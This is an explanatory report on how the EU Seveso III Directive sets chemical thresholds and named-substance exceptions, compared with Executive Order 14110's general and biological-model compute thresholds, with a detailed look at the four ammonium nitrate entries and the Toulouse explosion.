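# Named-substance entries in chemical law and lower compute thresholds for biological AI models

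## Chemical quantities and training compute as legal thresholds

The Seveso III Directive is the European Union's main law on preventing major accidents at sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Its duties apply once a site holds a set tonnage of a dangerous substance, called the qualifying quantity. For most substances, this quantity depends on a broad class, such as "acutely toxic" or "oxidising solid". An annex also has 48 entries for particular substances, grades and groups. Each entry has its own quantity, which replaces the class quantity and may be smaller or larger.

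Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, applied a similar structure to artificial intelligence. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (the general threshold). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, meaning the letters of DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 (the biological threshold).

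For both chemicals and AI models, lawmakers must decide when a general rule needs an exception for one named thing. The chemical threshold measures the amount of material on a site, while the AI threshold measures the compute used to train a model.

### Establishments and their two tiers

Seveso duties apply to an establishment, which the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) defines as the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present in one or more installations. It includes any tanks, pipework, warehouses and private railway sidings there. The operator counts the largest amount of each substance that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. The directive does not cover military sites, transport, pipelines between sites, or most mining and landfill.

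According to the European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), the 27 member states had 11,059 such establishments in 2022, about a third of them in Germany. Power generation and supply made up 15% of them, fuel storage 11%, and wholesale and retail 9%, so many are not chemical factories. Major accidents at these establishments are rare, averaging under 22 a year from 2019 to 2022, according to the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025).

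Most dangerous substances have two qualifying quantities, a smaller one that makes an establishment lower-tier and a larger one that makes it upper-tier. A figure such as 50/200 means 50 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 tonnes for the upper tier. About 57% of establishments are lower-tier.

Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authority that they have done so. They must notify the authority of the substances on the site, with their quantities and physical form, and of anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. They must also write a major-accident prevention policy, put it into practice and review it at least every five years.

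An upper-tier operator must justify the site's safety in much more detail than a lower-tier operator. The European Union requires a safety report that identifies possible accident scenarios and demonstrates that the operator has taken the necessary measures against them. The operator of a new site submits this report before construction or operation starts, and must wait for the authority's conclusions before going ahead. The operator also draws up an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities normally draw up another for the surrounding area. People likely to be affected by an accident receive safety instructions without having to ask. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

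The European Commission found that in 2022 authorities had not tested 21% of the external emergency plans in the previous three years. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic for the shortfall.

A site's tier can depend on which substances the operator has to count. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), a collection of non-binding answers, gives the example of a warehouse with 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, for which the lower-tier threshold is 5 tonnes and the upper-tier threshold is 20. The operator claims that 16 of those tonnes are only passing through and fall under the exemption for transport. That would leave 4 tonnes, which is below even the lower-tier threshold. The group answers that the exemption does not apply, because the warehouse exists to store dangerous substances and continuously holds 20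 tonnes of them, so it is an upper-tier site. Brief peaks also count, since the directive has no exemption for a site that exceeds a qualifying quantity for only a few months.

### From test results to default quantities

The qualifying quantity for a substance without its own entry depends on its hazard category, a class of substances that share a tested property. The EU's regulation on classifying chemicals sets out the tests. For acute toxicity, the usual measure is the dose that kills half of the test animals, preferably rats. The regulation's chapter on *Acute toxicity* puts a substance in category 1 if that dose, when swallowed, is 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight. Category 2 covers doses above 5 and up to 50 milligrams per kilogram, category 3 up to 300, and category 4 up to 2,000. For gases, the measure is a concentration in air over four hours of exposure, and category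 1 covers values up to 100 parts per million by volume.

Oxidising solids, which make other materials burn more fiercely, are classified by comparison instead. Under the criteria, which reachonline.eu reproduces, a laboratory mixes the solid with cellulose and times how long the mixture burns. If it burns faster than a reference mixture of three parts potassium bromate to two parts cellulose, the solid belongs in category 1. Categories 2 and 3 use reference mixtures with less bromate. The test measures how strongly a solid intensifies a fire. According to a note to the criteria, some oxidising solids also present an explosion hazard when stored in large quantities, and some types of ammonium nitrate may do so under extreme conditions. A separate detonation test can assess this hazard.

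Seveso III then gives each hazard category a default quantity. The range is wide:

| Hazard category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acute toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Flammable gases, category 1 or 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Acute toxic, category 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Oxidising solids | 50 | 200 |
| Hazardous to aquatic life, acute 1 or chronic 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Flammable liquids, category 2 or 3, in ordinary storage | 5,000 | 50,000 |

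Test results determine which row a substance belongs in. The legislature chooses each row's tonnages, which are the same for every substance in the row, even if people store and handle those substances differently. The European Union distinguishes hazard, a substance's intrinsic potential to do damage, from risk, the likelihood of a specific effect. Hazard and quantity determine the tier, so two operators with identical stocks are in the same tier even if one is more careful.

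Many substances fall into more than one category, in which case the lowest quantity applies. White phosphorus, an example from the Seveso Expert Group, catches fire in air (50/200), is acutely toxic in category 2 (50/200) and is hazardous to aquatic life (100/200). Its default is therefore 50/200. The other forms of phosphorus had no harmonised EU classification relevant to Seveso when the group wrote, so whether the directive covered them depended on how the manufacturer or importer classified them.

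Nor can an operator stay outside the directive by keeping many substances each a little below the line. The operator divides the amount of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold for a tier and adds the results, with separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. If any sum is 1 or more, the establishment is in that tier. For example, a site with 3 tonnes of a category 1 poison and 25 tonnes of a category 2 poison is below the lower-tier thresholds of 5 and 50 tonnes, but it is a lower-tier establishment because 3/5 + 25/50 = 1.1.

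### Training compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts again and again as it processes training data. The adjusting comes down to elementary arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding pairs of numbers. One such step is an operation, and training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training. (Engineers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operations, after the format in which computers store most of these numbers.)

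According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^23 operations would take about 530 of these chips a week, and 10^26 would take about 10,000 of them a year. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments and assuming a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic. At the same price, a 10^23 run would cost about $70,000. These are 2024 figures, and the amount of computing that a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years. At these prices, a well-funded university laboratory could plausibly reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, but only very rich companies could reach the general threshold of 10^26.

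Developers can work out a model's training compute before they train it. For the most common type of language model, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a small unit of training data such as part of a word or one amino acid in a protein. In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research trained a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, with 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the same figure in its survey *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Training took more than five months on 768 A100 chips. At full speed, the chips would have needed about four weeks, so the chip-weeks above are a minimum.

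Compute appeals to regulators mostly because it can be estimated before training. A model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists, and testing them properly is slow and open to dispute. Developers already have to budget for compute, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or training data. The threshold is also hard to game, because with a given training method, using less compute generally produces a less capable model.

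Training compute is linked to danger through a chain of correlations. As compute grows, a model's error on its training task falls in a fairly regular way, a pattern called a scaling law. Lower error tends to go with more capability, and more capability with more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler concede that every link is imperfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". They want to use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests would then help to decide what safety measures the developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same position, and rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

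Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose 2024 critique Heim and Koessler answer, questioned whether compute tracks risk well and argued that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler's figures lend some support to the second point. They estimate that the largest models of mid-2024 took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train and that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, new models would exceed a threshold set just above the largest existing ones within two years. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A model below the threshold may now do what only a model above it could do before. Heim and Koessler respond that regulators will have to keep revising the threshold, but they do not claim to know in which direction.

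### Biological models

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data to do biological tasks. Much of this data resembles text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string with one letter for each amino acid. They write DNA as a string in an alphabet of four letters. Developers have therefore borrowed methods from language modelling, and several biological models use the transformer, the basic design behind OpenAI's GPT models.

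ESM2, from Meta, is a model of protein sequences. Its developers hid some of the letters in known proteins and trained the model to fill them in, and it learned regularities that help predict a protein's structure and function. HyenaDNA predicts where a DNA sequence contains regulatory elements such as promoters, where a cell begins to copy a gene. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Epoch AI points out that the boundaries between tasks are loose. For example, researchers have since adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict whether changing a single amino acid will disrupt a human protein.

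Chatbots run on general-purpose models, usually large language models, which answer requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. ESM2 cannot answer questions in English. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools by the misuse each might allow. In its analysis of the executive order, someone with bad intentions might use a chatbot to gather information and plan an attack, while a biological design tool might help them design a new pathogen or toxin, or change a dangerous sequence enough to get it past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders.

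Biological models are also much smaller. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about one-hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Even xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was very large for its field, was only about the scale of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

Compute is a less certain guide to what biological models can do than to what chatbots can do. Epoch AI says that protein language models have benefited greatly from larger size and more compute. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds elsewhere but are unsure that they make sense in biology. They found little research on scaling laws there, and they think data quality matters much more for a specialised tool like AlphaFold 2. They also worry that a threshold low enough to cover such tools would bring in a great many developers. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks,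 because Epoch AI's claim is about models built like language models, for which Heim and Koessler think a threshold could work.

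## How a named entry replaces the default quantity

EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2012) contains Annex I to the Seveso III Directive, which gives default quantities in Part 1 and named entries in Part 2. Where both parts cover a substance, the quantities in Part 2 apply. Chlorine's entry brings a site under the directive at 10 tonnes instead of the default 50. Oxygen's entry raises the threshold from the same default to 200 tonnes.

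A substance with several hazards and no entry, such as white phosphorus, gets the lowest of its default quantities under Note 6 to the annex. An entry overrides this result too. Ammonia is a flammable gas (10/50) that is also toxic when inhaled (50/200) and hazardous to aquatic life (100/200). Note 6 alone would give it 10/50, but its entry sets the quantity at 50/200.

When a substance fits two entries, the lower quantity applies. Methanol has its own entry at 500/5,000, while petroleum products and alternative fuels share an entry at 2,500/25,000. The Seveso Expert Group therefore answers that methanol cannot count as an alternative fuel, even if a company sells it as fuel.

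Seven named entries revert to the default quantity under certain conditions. Propylamine's entry, for example, sets 500/2,000 but refers to Note 21. If an operator keeps propylamine above its boiling point, Note 21 applies the default for a flammable liquid in that state, 10/50. If high pressure or temperature could create a major-accident hazard in some other way, the quantity is 50/200. Methanol's entry does not refer to Note 21, so its quantity stays at 500/5,000 even when it is heated above its boiling point.

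An entry changes a substance's threshold quantity but not its hazards, so the operator still includes the substance when adding up fractions. Suppose a site holds 4 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of unnamed category 2 poisons. The operator divides the chlorine by its named threshold of 10 tonnes and the rest by the default of 50, which gives 4/10 + 30/50 = 1, so the site is lower-tier. If chlorine had no entry, the sum would be 34/50, or 0.68, and the site would be outside the directive.

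The entry also determines how large a stock the operator can ignore. The annex lets operators leave out a stock of up to 2% of the qualifying quantity if it is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For phosgene, a toxic gas with a lower-tier entry of 0.3 tonnes, that limit is 6 kilograms. With a default of 50 tonnes, it would be 1 tonne.

### What the entries do to the default

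The EU sets harmonised classifications for many substances, and suppliers must use them. The table below compares the default quantities based on these classifications with the quantities in the named entries. Most of the classifications come from the European Commission's *Annex (part 1) to the COMMISSION REGULATION (EU) …/… of XXX* (2017), a draft update of the official list. Those for chlorine and petroleum products come from the Seveso Expert Group. In each pair of quantities, the lower tier comes first.

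| Substance | Hazard that sets the default | Default (tonnes) | Named entry (tonnes) | Entry compared with default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene | Acute toxicity, category 2 | 50/200 | 0.3/0.75 | 167 and 267 times lower |
| Methyl isocyanate | Acute toxicity, category 1 or 2 | 5/20 or 50/200 | upper tier only: 0.15 | 133 or 1,333 times lower |
| Fluorine | Acute toxicity, category 2; oxidising gas | 50/200 | 10/20 | 5 and 10 times lower |
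| Chlorine | Acute toxicity, category 2 | 50/200 | 10/25 | 5 and 8 times lower |
| Hydrogen | Flammable gas | 10/50 | 5/50 | 2 times lower, then equal |
| Boron trifluoride | Acute toxicity, category 2 | 50/200 | 5/20 | 10 times lower in both tiers |
| Anhydrous ammonia | Flammable gas | 10/50 | 50/200 | 5 and 4 times higher |
| Oxygen | Oxidising gas | 50/200 | 200/2,000 | 4 and 10 times higher |
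| Methanol | Toxicity | 50/200 | 500/5,000 | 10 and 25 times higher |
| Petroleum products | Hazard to aquatic life | 200/500 | 2,500/25,000 | 12.5 and 50 times higher |
| Nickel compounds in inhalable powder form | Cancer | no category | upper tier only: 1 | no comparison |

The figure for phosgene depends on its classification in category 2, which the EU's list marks with an asterisk as a minimum carried over from an older classification system. A supplier with data that point to a stricter category must use that category. If phosgene belongs in category 1, its default is 5/20, and the entry is only 17 times lower for the lower tier and 27 times for the upper. The classifications of fluorine and boron trifluoride have the same asterisk.

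Methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people. Its entry has only an upper-tier figure, 0.15 tonnes (150 kilograms). The table gives two ratios because the default quantity depends on the chemical's toxicity category, but even the category 1 default is 133 times higher than the entry. Five other entries have only an upper-tier figure. According to the Seveso Expert Group, the duties to notify the authority and to write a safety report then both begin at that figure. A site can therefore go directly from having no Seveso duties to having all of them.

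An entry can also change the quantity for only one tier. Hydrogen's entry halves the lower-tier quantity, so more sites become lower-tier, but the upper-tier quantity stays at 50 tonnes.

### Why some entries raise the quantity

Methanol and petroleum products each have more than one hazard, so whether their named entries are stricter or more lenient than the default depends on which hazard is used for comparison. As ordinary flammable liquids, both would get 5,000/50,000, and their entries are stricter than that. But methanol is also toxic, which would lower its default to 50/200, and petroleum products are typically also hazardous to aquatic life, which would lower theirs to 200/500. Their entries are more lenient than these lower figures.

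The previous directive, Seveso II, had a separate entry for petrol and other petroleum spirits, with quantities of 5,000/50,000. A working group then studied accidents that had harmed the environment and found that petroleum substances were involved more often than other environmentally dangerous substances but did less damage for a given quantity. The group also knew that an ongoing review of their effects on aquatic life could change their classification, and it wanted the law to treat them consistently. It therefore recommended keeping a separate entry, extending it to middle distillates such as diesel, and lowering the quantities to 2,000/5,000.

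The Commission accepted the separate entry but not the figures. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (EU Monitor, 2001), it proposed 2,500/25,000 instead, because the group's quantities would have put "undue burdens on industry and the competent authorities". The proposed upper-tier quantity was five times what the experts had recommended, but half the quantity then in force for petrol. The proposal therefore tightened the rule for petrol, although the resulting entry is far looser than the default for substances with the same effect on aquatic life.

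The Seveso Expert Group says the quantities are also high because technology and safety systems for petrol are very standardised and the legislature did not want the directive to cover small petrol stations. The default quantities depend on a substance's hazards and, for flammable liquids, also on whether heat or pressure adds to the danger. They do not take into account how safely an industry handles the substance.

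A generous entry gives operators a reason to claim that their substance belongs in it, and several of the group's answers deal with such claims:

- Pentane does not count as a petroleum product, because it is an individual substance separated from crude oil and petroleum products are mixtures.
- A chemical that a company will later add to petrol in small amounts does not count either. Its own properties determine its classification, whatever its final use.
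- A fuel additive that is mostly solvent naphtha or diesel can count if the petroleum content is what makes it hazardous. If other environmentally hazardous ingredients make up more than 25%, the ordinary environmental category applies.
- Petrol with up to 5% ethanol counts when it is for use in vehicles. A blend with more ethanol must meet the conditions for alternative fuels, which include being no more flammable and no more harmful to the environment than petroleum products.

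The quantities for methanol and oxygen are harder to explain. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which led to Seveso III, carried both over unchanged from Seveso II, so any reasons for them predate the proposal.

### Entries that preserve an older quantity

Ammonia, boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide got their entries because the EU changed the way it classifies chemicals. *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments* (Gyenes, 2011) reports on the working group that adapted Annex I to the new system. The group's two main aims were to keep the existing level of protection and to avoid extending the directive unless the risk of a major accident was significant.

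Under the old system, ammonia counted as toxic and had a quantity of 50/200. The new system also classified it as a flammable gas, which would have lowered the quantity to 10/50. But ammonia is hard to ignite, and its flammability class was a compromise in both systems. Under the new system's strict criteria, it would normally belong in category 1, but the EU put it in category 2. The group recommended a named entry that would keep ammonia at 50/200.

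Boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide had the opposite problem. The old system classified both as very toxic, with a quantity of 5/20, while the new one put them in acute toxicity category 2. The group expected this to raise their quantities or remove them from the directive, so it recommended named entries at 5/20.

The Commission's 2010 proposal included all three entries to keep the thresholds unchanged, and they do match those in Seveso II. However, ammonia's threshold is several times higher than the Seveso III default, and boron trifluoride's is a tenth of its default.

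An entry also protects a quantity from later changes in classification. The European Commission, in its *Impact Assessment* (2010), pointed out that companies would keep producing new data under EU chemicals law, which could lead to new classifications and automatically change what the directive covers. If the EU moved boron trifluoride to category 1, its quantity would still be 5/20. The disadvantage is that even if new data show that an entry's quantity is wrong, it stays the same until someone amends the annex.

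The working group was wary of relying on names. Gyenes records the objections that listing only a few substances would treat similar ones unequally and that general categories were a much better concept. The group could have named all 11 chemicals in the old system that can cause irreversible organ damage after a single exposure. It preferred a new category at 50/200, which Seveso III includes, because a list of names would be longer and less transparent for users, and would make it difficult to cover other substances with the same hazard in future.

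The group drew up candidate entries in case the new categories treated certain substances too leniently. Piperidine and two other amines, all at 50/200, later became entries, but vitamin D2 powder, which the group suggested at 5/20, did not.

### Hazards without a category

The health categories in Part 1 cover acute toxicity and organ damage after a single exposure, but not cancer. The working group also decided against a category for damage from repeated exposure, because it did not consider such damage relevant to a major accident.

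The directive therefore covers a substance whose only serious hazard is cancer only if it is named. The entry for nickel compounds brings in some nickel powders, and another entry lists 17 carcinogens at 0.5/2. Some of the listed carcinogens have other hazards that would bring them in anyway. Hydrazine, for example, is toxic by inhalation and would have a default of 50/200, so naming it lowers its quantity 100-fold in both tiers.

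### How entries describe a substance

Most entries identify a substance by its chemical name. Many also have a CAS number, an international registry number for chemicals, but the annex gives it only as an indication. One CAS number can cover forms of a substance with different hazards. For example, the Seveso Expert Group lists the same number for red and white phosphorus.

Some entries cover a group of substances, and the operator counts everything in the group together. A depot with 1,500 tonnes of petrol and 1,500 tonnes of diesel has 3,000 tonnes of petroleum products. That is above the lower-tier quantity of 2,500 tonnes, even though neither fuel reaches it alone.

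Physical form matters only where the annex states it. The nickel entry covers five compounds, and only as inhalable powder. The Seveso Expert Group treats that list as complete, so nickel metal is outside the entry even as a powder. Certain fertilisers based on potassium nitrate have a quantity of 5,000/10,000 as granules but 1,250/5,000 as crystals. Liquefied flammable gases have an entry at 50/200, but town gas, an older fuel gas, gets the flammable-gas default of 10/50 unless it is liquefied.

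Other entries apply only at certain concentrations. Formaldehyde has a quantity of 5/50 at a concentration of 90% or more, while the quantities for weaker solutions depend on their hazard categories. Bleach mixtures get 200/500 instead of the default of 100/200 if they contain less than 5% active chlorine and their only Seveso hazard is acute toxicity to aquatic life caused by their sodium hypochlorite. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, which depend partly on its concentration, and three of them set higher quantities than the default for oxidising solids.

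If an entry gives no concentration, a mixture counts as the pure substance while it stays within certain concentration limits. The Seveso Expert Group explains that diluted methanol stops counting as pure methanol once it no longer has the same hazard classifications.

The entry for dioxins and the related furans measures equivalent toxicity. These compounds vary enormously in how poisonous they are, so the annex gives 17 of them a factor relative to TCDD, the dioxin released in the 1976 accident near Seveso in Italy that gave the directive its name. The operator multiplies the mass of each compound by its factor and adds the results:

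m₁ × f₁ + m₂ × f₂ + m₃ × f₃ + …

Upper-tier duties begin when the total reaches 1 kilogram. Half a kilogram of TCDD, which has a factor of 1, and 4 kilograms of a compound with a factor of 0.1 together count as 0.9 kilograms, just below the limit. The least toxic compounds in the table have a factor of 0.0003, so a site would need about 3.3 tonnes of one of them to reach the limit.

### The executive order's factor of 1,000

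Executive Order 14110 set its biological threshold 1,000 times lower than its general threshold. Few chemical entries differ that much from the default. Most of the ratios in the table are between 2 and 50. Phosgene's ratios are 167 and 267 if it belongs in category 2, and methyl isocyanate's ratio is above 1,000 only if it belongs in category 2 as well. The dioxin entry's quantity, 1 kilogram, is 20,000 times lower than 20 tonnes, the smallest upper-tier default in Part 1.

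The chemical and AI ratios have different meanings, however. A ratio between two tonnages can roughly reflect how poisonous the substances are. The lower-tier default quantity is ten times higher for category 2 poisons than for category 1, and the category's upper limit for an oral lethal dose is also ten times higher. Default quantities of two poisons at these upper limits therefore contain the same number of lethal doses.

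Training compute has no comparable link to harm. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute is not known to be a thousand times more dangerous per operation. Part of the gap between the thresholds may reflect the smaller size of biological models, which Heim and Koessler estimate generally need about one-hundredth of the compute. A threshold 100 times lower would have treated the two kinds of model about equally for their size, and the executive order's threshold was ten times lower still. This arithmetic is rough because biological models vary widely in size, but it suggests that the order was much less strict towards them than the factor of 1,000 implies.

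## Why ammonium nitrate has four entries

Farmers use ammonium nitrate, a salt, as a nitrogen fertiliser, and explosives makers mix it with fuel oil for blasting in quarries. *Ammonium Nitrate Safety*, Wood and Duffield's summary of a workshop that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre held in early 2002, reports that world production exceeded 20 million tonnes in 1998, over a third of it in Europe. Seveso III has four named entries for the compound, defined in Notes 13 to 16 of Annex I. The lower-tier quantity ranges from 10 to 5,000 tonnes depending on the entry, so an operator has to know which note a stock falls under.

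The table compares each entry with the 50/200 default for oxidising solids. The last column gives the result for a site that holds 400 tonnes of one grade and no other dangerous substance.

| Note and grade | Quantity (tonnes) | Compared with 50/200 | Site with 400 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13: fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000/10,000 | 100 and 50 times higher | Outside the directive |
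| 14: fertiliser grade | 1,250/5,000 | 25 times higher in both tiers | Outside the directive |
| 15: technical grade | 350/2,500 | 7 and 12.5 times higher | Lower-tier |
| 16: off-specification material | 10/50 | 5 and 4 times lower | Upper-tier |

Only the entry for off-specification material is stricter than 50/200 tonnes. An operator holding 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate may have no Seveso duties or all of them, depending on which entry applies.

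### How the hazard varies

Ammonium nitrate does not burn, but as an oxidiser it can intensify a fire even without air. If it gets hot enough, it decomposes and gives off toxic gases, mainly nitrogen oxides and ammonia. It can also explode. Wood and Duffield say that flames, sparks and friction cannot detonate uncontaminated ammonium nitrate, and that a shock wave needs a great deal of energy to do so. Detonation becomes easier if the grains contain voids or are contaminated with organic matter or fuel.

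Manufacturers therefore make two physically different products from nearly the same chemical. Fertiliser grains are dense, so they absorb few contaminants and resist detonation. Grains for explosives are porous so that they can soak up oil, and they detonate more readily.

A detonation also dies out if the heap is narrower than a certain width, called the critical diameter. For dense ammonium nitrate with a bulk density of 1.0 grams per cubic centimetre, this width is more than 7 metres. It is much smaller for porous grains, and a change in density of only 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre can change it considerably.

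The burning test for oxidising solids doesn't measure any of this, so dense fertiliser and the porous grains used in explosives could get the same default quantity.

### The four notes

The notes express a product's ammonium nitrate content as the amount of nitrogen the ammonium nitrate contributes. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35% nitrogen by weight, so the three limits of 15.75%, 24.5% and 28% nitrogen correspond to 45%, 70% and 80% ammonium nitrate. The Seveso Expert Group says that operators must count every nitrate ion for which the mixture has a matching ammonium ion, whatever salts the ions came from. A blend of potassium nitrate and ammonium sulphate therefore counts as containing ammonium nitrate, even if none was added as an ingredient.

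**Note 13** covers compound fertilisers, which combine ammonium nitrate with phosphate, potash or both, if they are capable of self-sustaining decomposition. This means that once part of the fertiliser has started to decompose, the reaction continues without outside heat. In the United Nations trough test for this, a laboratory heats one end of a trough of fertiliser until it decomposes, removes the heat and watches whether the decomposition spreads. To be covered, a fertiliser that is between 45% and 70% ammonium nitrate must also either contain no more than 0.4% combustible matter or pass a detonation test. At 45% or less, there is no limit on combustible matter.

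Chlorides speed up decomposition, so fertilisers containing potassium chloride are prone to it. The main danger is toxic gas. Wood and Duffield list a 1987 accident at a French store, where 1,450 tonnes of compound fertiliser decomposed and 20,000 residents had to leave, and a 1963 accident at a Dutch store, where 4,000 tonnes gave off toxic fumes. Both amounts are below today's lower-tier quantity of 5,000 tonnes.

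This entry may be less lenient than the table suggests. Without Note 13, most of these fertilisers would probably fall outside the directive altogether rather than get the default of 50/200. Under the transport rules that Wood and Duffield summarise, fertilisers of this composition belong to Class 9 (miscellaneous dangerous goods), not Class 5.1 (oxidisers), and Part 1 of the Seveso annex has no category for self-sustaining decomposition. The transport class does not prove that the directive would exclude them, because a fertiliser near the 70% limit might still test as an oxidiser under the EU's own classification rules. For fertilisers that do not test as oxidisers, the entry, like the one for nickel powders, covers a hazard that the categories miss.

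**Note 14** covers fertilisers with more ammonium nitrate, generally above 70%. The threshold is 80% for mixtures with limestone, dolomite or calcium carbonate that is at least 90% pure, and 45% for mixtures with ammonium sulphate. Every fertiliser under this note must meet the EU's requirements for resistance to detonation.

The EU has had such requirements since the 1980s, when the European Commission issued a directive on fertilisers with a high nitrogen content. *The Ammonium Nitrate Materials (High Nitrogen Content) Safety Regulations 2003* (2003) contains a British version of the test. The laboratory first puts the whole sample through five cycles of heating to 50 °C and cooling. It then packs the material into a steel tube that rests on lead cylinders, sets off a charge of plastic explosive in the tube, and records how far the blast has crushed each cylinder. If the detonation dies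 out along the tube, the blast crushes the cylinders at the far end less. Each sample goes through two such tests.

**Note 15** covers technical-grade ammonium nitrate, including the porous grains used in explosives. It requires no detonation test, but limits combustible matter to 0.4% in products with 70% to 80% ammonium nitrate and to 0.2% in products with more. It also covers solutions in water that are more than 80% ammonium nitrate. Under the transport rules, ammonium nitrate with more than 0.2% combustible matter is an explosive. If the same product also counts as an explosive under Seveso, its default thresholds are 10/50 tonnes, so less than 1% oil can reduce the lower threshold from 350 tonnes to 10.

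**Note 16** sets the same 10/50 for off-specification material, and a stock can come under it in several ways:

- The manufacturer rejected it during production.
- A user returned fertiliser or technical-grade material to a manufacturer, temporary store or reprocessing plant because it no longer met the specifications in Note 14 or 15.
- It is a fertiliser that would otherwise come under Note 14, or under the 45% to 70% part of Note 13, but it does not meet the detonation requirements.

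When a fertiliser fails the test, its lower-tier threshold falls 125-fold if it was under Note 14 and 500-fold if it was under Note 13. A small quantity of rejects can therefore change a site's tier. Suppose a depot holds 1,000 tonnes of sound fertiliser under Note 14 and 2 tonnes of rejects, and both count as oxidising solids. Dividing each quantity by its threshold and adding the results gives 1,000/1,250 + 2/10 = 1, so the depot is lower-tier. If the 2 tonnes were sound, the depot would be outside the directive.

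### Two entries before Toulouse

Seveso II, adopted in 1996, had only two entries for ammonium nitrate. One set thresholds of 350 and 2,500 tonnes for ammonium nitrate, mixtures containing more than 80% of it, and solutions above 90%. The other set thresholds of 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes for fertilisers, with the same 80% limit for compound fertilisers. Wood and Duffield tried to find the reason for the 80% limit and could not. Regulators had long treated it as the point where explosive properties become significant, but some explosion hazard remains below it. In Germany, where farmers no longer used fertilisers above 80%, the directive covered no fertiliser factories or stores.

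On 21 September 2001, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the Grande Paroisse (AZF) chemical factory in Toulouse, about 3 kilometres from the city centre. The explosion killed 30 people, 8 of them outside the site, and injured more than 2,500. Early estimates put the material damage at €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion.

Wood and Duffield give the main findings of the French environment ministry's inspectorate, which reported the following month. The building held discarded product that did not meet specifications. It had a permit for 500 tonnes and contained between 300 and 400 tonnes that day. From the damage, investigators estimated the blast was equivalent to 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT, which would have required 40 to 80 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to detonate. The blast left a crater about 40 metres wide and 7 metres deep. Outside firms ran the building under the supervision of the factory's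 dispatch department. The day before, someone had brought in 15 to 20 tonnes of ammonium nitrate with an additive that the factory was still testing. The inspectorate had not found the cause. It thought some source of energy must have set off the detonation, but would not speculate about what it was.

The Commission was already preparing to amend Seveso II after a cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania and a fireworks explosion at Enschede in the Netherlands. In a December 2001 memorandum, reproduced by EU Monitor, it decided not to add a response to Toulouse immediately. It wrote that the Toulouse site, unlike those at Baia Mare and Enschede, "was fully covered by the obligations of the Directive", and it did not want to delay bringing other sites under the law. But it noted that housing close to the factory had made the consequences worse, and it promised to reconsider once the investigations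 were complete.

The workshop took place a few weeks later, with about 90 people from governments and industry. French officials reported that most ammonium nitrate factories and stores they had inspected since the explosion had failed to identify the risks of substandard product. They wanted the law to mention such material explicitly. Participants then put forward several ways of changing the thresholds:

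- setting 10/50 for off-specification material, the same as for explosives
- treating pure ammonium nitrate and the most concentrated fertilisers as explosives too, also at 10/50
- treating all concentrated fertilisers as ordinary oxidisers, at 50/200
- covering products below 80% ammonium nitrate, possibly with higher thresholds for bagged material, which is less likely to become contaminated

The European Parliament voted in July 2002 for the four grades and their quantities. The Council of the European Union's *Projet d'exposé des motifs du Conseil* (2003), its draft statement of reasons, repeats that the Toulouse site was already covered, but says there was a clear feeling in both institutions that the amendment should respond to the accident. The Council accepted Parliament's four grades but slightly changed some percentages. The grades became law in the European Parliament and Council's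 *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003), which member states had to apply by July 2005.

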